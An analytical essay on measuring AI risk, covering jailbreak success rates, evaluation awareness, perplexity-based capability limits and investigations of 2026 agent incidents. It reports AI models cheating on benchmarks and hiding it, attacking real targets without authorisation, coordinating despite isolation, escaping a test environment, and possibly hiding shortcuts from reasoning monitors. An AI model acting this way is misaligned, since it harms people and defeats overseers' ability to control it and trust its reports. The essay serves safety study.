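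Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse measure the chance that an attacker gets round them in one attempt. For requests about chemical weapons, that chance is 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. But real attackers can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Neon.

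Attempts are not really independent, as Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026 shows. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 per participant, and 2.8 per cent of the messages got round a safeguard. If every message had had a 2.8 per cent chance, anyone who sent 1,200 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Yet 74 per cent of the participants never did, and the rest succeeded an average of 133 times each. Either effort or skill was concentrated in a minority, so the 2.8 per cent average, though correct, does not describe the typical participant or the dangerous one.

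### What counts as cheating

The definition of cheating can greatly change a score. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra at chess against a strong computer opponent. The model was told that the test was of "your ability" to play, and it had access to a chess program. It used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final answer. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, the model used the program in none of 5 games.

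The change is far too large to be luck, but five games are too few to show that the cheating had stopped. A model that cheated 45 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of playing five honest games. Hoang suggests that an AI model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability. That is a fair objection to calling all 20 games cheating, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't mention the program. A benchmark that recorded separately whether the model used the program and whether it disclosed this would be more informative than one that reported a cheating rate of 100 per cent.

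Cheating also spoils tests of what a model can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. On average, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheats such as looking up a published solution. Telling the models not to cheat reduced the cheating but did not end it.

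A model that cheats on a test of skill looks more skilled than it is, so a regulator who uses the test to decide whether the model is dangerous will err on the side of caution. Discarding the cheated runs would still be a mistake, because they are good evidence of how the model behaves when it can't do the task honestly.

Reports from real use have the opposite strengths and weaknesses to benchmarks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and rates the damage as negligible in 1,468, minor in 1,373, significant in 618 and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 121. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI model did the sorting. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than about a small annoyance. The collection can't give a failure rate, as a benchmark does, because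 nobody knows how many tasks went well. But it does describe what went wrong for particular users, and a benchmark designer could turn these accounts into new scenarios.

### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a relief valve, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but an AI model can recognise a test without anyone intending it to, from clues such as an implausible company name or an opportunity to misbehave that is too convenient.

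The effect on a score could be large. A model might misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 2 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent, the measured rate will fall to 0.5 per cent. The developer will then report a fourfold improvement, even though the model still misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks.

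This is a current concern for the strongest models. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, describes increased signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. Its cheating rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is low, at 0.8 per cent. But if it had recognised nine in ten scenarios as tests and never cheated in those, its rate in the rest would be 8 per cent. There is no evidence that this happened, but the score can't rule it out. Keeping the questions private stops a model from memorising the answers, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising an artificial scenario as a test.

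Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. Hoang's chess prompt said that it was an evaluation, and GPT-6 Astra used the chess program anyway. A model might behave worse in a test if it treats the scenario as a game in which nobody can get hurt. So evaluation awareness makes a score harder to interpret, but we can't assume that the true rate of misbehaviour is higher than the measured rate.

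One check is to compare the runs in which a model mentions being tested with those in which it doesn't. This is worth doing, but the two sets of runs may differ in other ways, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also contain the strongest temptations. The check also relies on the model writing down what it has noticed.

Training could make what a model writes less reliable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. If a developer penalises a model whenever this reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, but it may also learn to stop mentioning them. Suppose that in 1,000 tasks the model took 100 shortcuts and mentioned 90 of them before the training, and took 60 and mentioned 30 afterwards. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 10 to 30.

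A safety measure that counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning would show a fall of two thirds. The total number of shortcuts would have fallen by 40 per cent, which is still an improvement, but the number the model took without mentioning them would have tripled from 10 to 30.

This would be another case of Goodhart's law, because the penalty makes the written reasoning a target. To find out whether training has reduced shortcuts, a developer has to compare what the model wrote with what it did, such as which files it changed.

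## Should limits on advanced AI rest on a number?

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their models may become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal's two principles. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman suggested a single score, perplexity, as the shared measure.

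### Capability and risk

A limit can restrict what a model is able to do or how much harm it is likely to cause. A capability limit might apply once a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A risk limit might apply once the chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people exceeds 1 in 10,000 a year.

AI companies have mostly chosen capability limits. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, requires safeguards when a model reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability and stricter ones at "Critical". Google DeepMind calls the thresholds in its framework "critical capability levels". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to define tiers of risk, which must be defined in terms of capabilities but may also include estimates of risk.

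Capability is easier to test than risk because a tester can set the model a task today and mark the result. Risk also depends on who uses the model, what safeguards surround it and how well others can defend themselves. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt a serious attack, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and a new model would raise that chance to 0.3 per cent for any group that could use it freely.

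| Situation | Groups trying | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards stop nine groups in ten from using the model | 100 | 0.12 |
| No safeguards | 100 | 0.3 |
| No safeguards, and the easier task attracts more groups | 1,000 | 3 |

The model is equally capable in the last three rows, but the risk differs by a factor of 25. A capability test is much better at ruling out a danger than at measuring it. If a model can't help with the attack at all, the number of groups that would have asked for its help doesn't matter.

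Even ruling out a danger requires assuming that testers have drawn out the model's full ability and that nobody can add to it later. In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) criticised the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, on these grounds. Several models that each fall below a threshold might exceed it together, and users can extend a model's abilities after release by giving it tools or more time to think. Kasirzadeh also objected that the policy did not justify the figures in its definition of a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

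*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both kinds of limit. A company would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. This seems right because it forces the company to state the assumptions in the table above, which outsiders can then dispute.

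A few researchers have tried to produce the missing estimates. Murray and colleagues ran a pilot study in 2025 in which experts saw models' results on a benchmark of hacking tasks and then estimated probabilities for steps in an attack. They found the method promising, but nobody can yet check such estimates against a record of attacks. In that respect, the estimates resemble the expert judgements used in a nuclear risk assessment. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference in April 2025, calls for a proper measurement science for AI risk. More precise and repeatable tests would make capability scores easier to compare, but the number of groups who will attempt an attack would still be a guess.

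### Why anyone would want a number

A number fixed in advance can prevent an argument over whether to proceed. On the night before Challenger's launch, Boisjoly had to persuade a room of managers to postpone it. If NASA had already had a firm rule against launching below 40°F, the engineers could have pointed to the forecast. The people who set such a rule also don't yet know whose project it will delay.

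Outsiders can often check a number more easily than a judgement. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. They would need less trust if a company had to run its model on a shared test and keep the score within a set limit.

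Some laws already use thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and a Californian law of 2025 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A company can estimate the figure before training begins, and it is hard to dispute afterwards. But the link between computation and capability weakens as training methods improve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report, reports a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run would have allowed those models.

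### Perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted a measure closer to what the model has learned. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern AI rests mainly on training models to predict text, and that companies should track how well they predict it.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*₁ is the probability it gave to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ to the second, and so on for *N* tokens, then

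perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

If the model gives the tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. The model's average uncertainty is the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

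Perplexity depends on how the model divides the text into tokens. If a second model splits the same passage into six tokens and also gives the whole passage a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is the sixth root of 64, which is 2. This is half the first model's perplexity, even though the second model predicts the passage no better. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would solve this particular problem.

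There is good evidence that a model's loss predicts its performance better than its size does. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on other tasks if they had the same loss. However, all the models in the study shared the same training text, tokenization and design, which models from rival companies do not.

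Pachocki published the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, gives approximate scores of 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Large advances in hacking and mathematics came once scores fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of 40 per cent, and a model at 0.76 gives it 47 per cent. This improvement in prediction is small compared with the gain in ability, although later training also contributed to that gain.

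Pachocki expects further new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say what they will be, and there are no tests for them yet. This makes it hard to decide where to set a limit. A toxicologist setting a limit for lead in water, by contrast, knows roughly what lead does at each dose.

There may also be little time to decide. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is partly an artefact of the measurement. The blogger doubts this, but notes that OpenAI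 describes the test sample as small.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December with the company's own loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that it measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news page, tabulates Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models. The table's last column is an index of overall capability that Anthropic calculates.

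| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Claude Sonnet have almost identical losses but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase argues from OpenAI's graph that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from other kinds of training.

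The capability index also has problems. The forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares a similar index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. So we can't say how much o3 improved on GPT-4o. But Kaplan's argument depends only on the order of the models, and the table is strong evidence against a limit that uses perplexity alone.

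Kaplan's second objection is that a company could worsen its model's score without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Such a model gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

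A subtler version would also work. Suppose 1 token in 100 contains a Z, and a company trains a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 to give each of those tokens a probability of one in a million. Each then adds ln 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 to the total, and the average rises to about 0.89, so a model that solves open mathematical problems would look almost as weak as GPT-4. An auditor who read the training code would probably notice this trick, but the auditor and the company might disagree about whether an unusual choice of training data was a trick.

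The third objection is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning if a limit covered only pretraining. Reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous stage, because a model can learn to satisfy the reward in ways its developer did not intend. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

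Pachocki had conceded much of this. He acknowledged that perplexity misses some advances, that companies' scores are hard to compare and don't correspond to practical tests, and that nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. He also proposed basing limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Kaplan wants to add a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Both scientists would therefore use several numbers, and their positions are closer than the headlines suggested.

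Larsen and colleagues would adopt an incomplete limit while people argue about a better one. They think a perplexity limit would slow progress somewhat, and that companies could extend it later. They also warn of an "overhang", in which companies keep finding better training methods during the pause but don't use them, so that capabilities could jump when the limit loosened. That jump would be worse than steady progress only if its harm outweighed the benefit of the extra time.

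The case for a perplexity limit is reasonable as long as everyone treats perplexity as one reason to stop. The limit would do more harm than good if regulators took a score above it as evidence that a model was safe.

### Asking why a model did it

None of these numbers measures how a model behaves when given a difficult task and a chance to break the rules. Investigators in Britain and the United States studied this behavior after two incidents in July 2026.

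In the British case, the AI Security Institute was testing models' hacking skills with real internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of these runs to its Mythos 5 model, which had 43 runs in total. The other models combined had 1 such run in 79, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

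The count shows which model to worry about but not why. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 had written that its human target was a simulated character in the exercise. If this was an honest mistake, clearer information might prevent another. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, asked how consistently the model made such statements, whether they explained its decision to attack, and whether the evidence supported them.

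The researchers recreated the moment before the attack, with a simulator in place of the internet. The model relied on a summary of its earlier work, so they edited that summary to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the target was real and had nothing to do with the test. In some runs they let the model continue its task, and in others they asked it directly about the target.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. But when it continued its task, it still attacked in every run, even with all 16 edits. Better information about the target would therefore not have been enough to stop it. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 31 per cent), so the instruction clearly helped but was not reliable.

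The researchers also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the target. All of them supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as a sign of "motivated reasoning". They acknowledge that their evidence comes largely from what models wrote about themselves, and that they lacked the training data to establish the cause.

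Their larger experiment shows why a limit based on behaviour also needs an explanation. They put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to complete an unauthorised attack. Mythos 5 did so in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 in none.

The two models wrote down quite different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same attitude might go ahead. The zero for Opus 5.5 is also uncertain because the newer Claude models often suspected that their conduct was being tested. A rule that admitted every model scoring below 1 per cent would treat the two as equally safe.

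The American case involved far more agents. During an evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), a small team spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, as members. The team wanted to know what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and how they had worked together.

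The investigators found that roughly 700 agents had communicated and coordinated, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. A model's perplexity is the same whether one copy is running or 700, but together the agents could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. This is close to the danger Kasirzadeh described in 2024, and a test of a single agent would not reveal it.

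Inquiries like these can't replace a limit. They take weeks, depend on the company's cooperation, and in both cases began after the agents had acted. But they can help show what to measure next. After METR's inquiry, for instance, a company could count how often supposedly isolated agents exchange messages and halt a test when the count rises above zero.

### Rules that change and still bind

In Issues in Science and Technology, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that oversight of AI should be designed on the assumption that every measure will decay. They want several measures that constrain one another instead of a single combined score. Each major evaluation would expire on a set date unless someone showed that it still worked. Independent reviewers would look for warning signs, such as scores that suddenly bunch at the top or improve while real-world results do not.

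Their main example is the Hubble Space Telescope, which NASA launched in 1990 with a misshapen mirror because the instrument that checked the mirror was faulty. They blame the lack of an effective independent check. But two cruder instruments had shown the error, and the contractor dismissed their results because it considered the faulty instrument more accurate. Using several measures helps only if people have decided beforehand what to do when the results conflict.

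That decision can matter more than the quality of the measures. Suppose a company has three tests with independent errors, and each test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any test flags the model | 0.8% | 27% |
| Stop only if all three do | 49% | 0.1% |

A company that promises to "consider" all three results hasn't said which row applies to it. The errors probably aren't independent, since a model that detects one test may detect the others.

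Expiry dates raise a similar problem. If the limit lapses along with the test, a company that wants to build a larger model gains by delaying the review. If the old limit stays in force until reviewers approve a new test, the company has a reason to help them finish. Gasser and colleagues don't settle which rule should apply, though their proposal depends on it.

American guidance on medical devices that use AI is a good model for flexible rules. It lets a manufacturer write a plan in advance for how it will change a device and check each change. The manufacturer can then improve the device without a new argument every time, because the regulator has already seen the conditions. An AI limit could work the same way. For example, companies could agree today that the limit will move from 0.76 to 0.74 once monitors catch 95 per cent of planted violations in an independent test.

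Without such conditions, a company can revise a limit that has become inconvenient. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, and Kaplan told *Time* magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped while competitors went ahead. The argument has some force, and it is also Altman and Brockman's reason for wanting shared rules. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

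Altman and Brockman's proposal does not yet specify the first limit, who would check it, or the penalty for crossing it. Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. The third party would need access to the training code and the power to keep a limit in place after a company has seen its own score.
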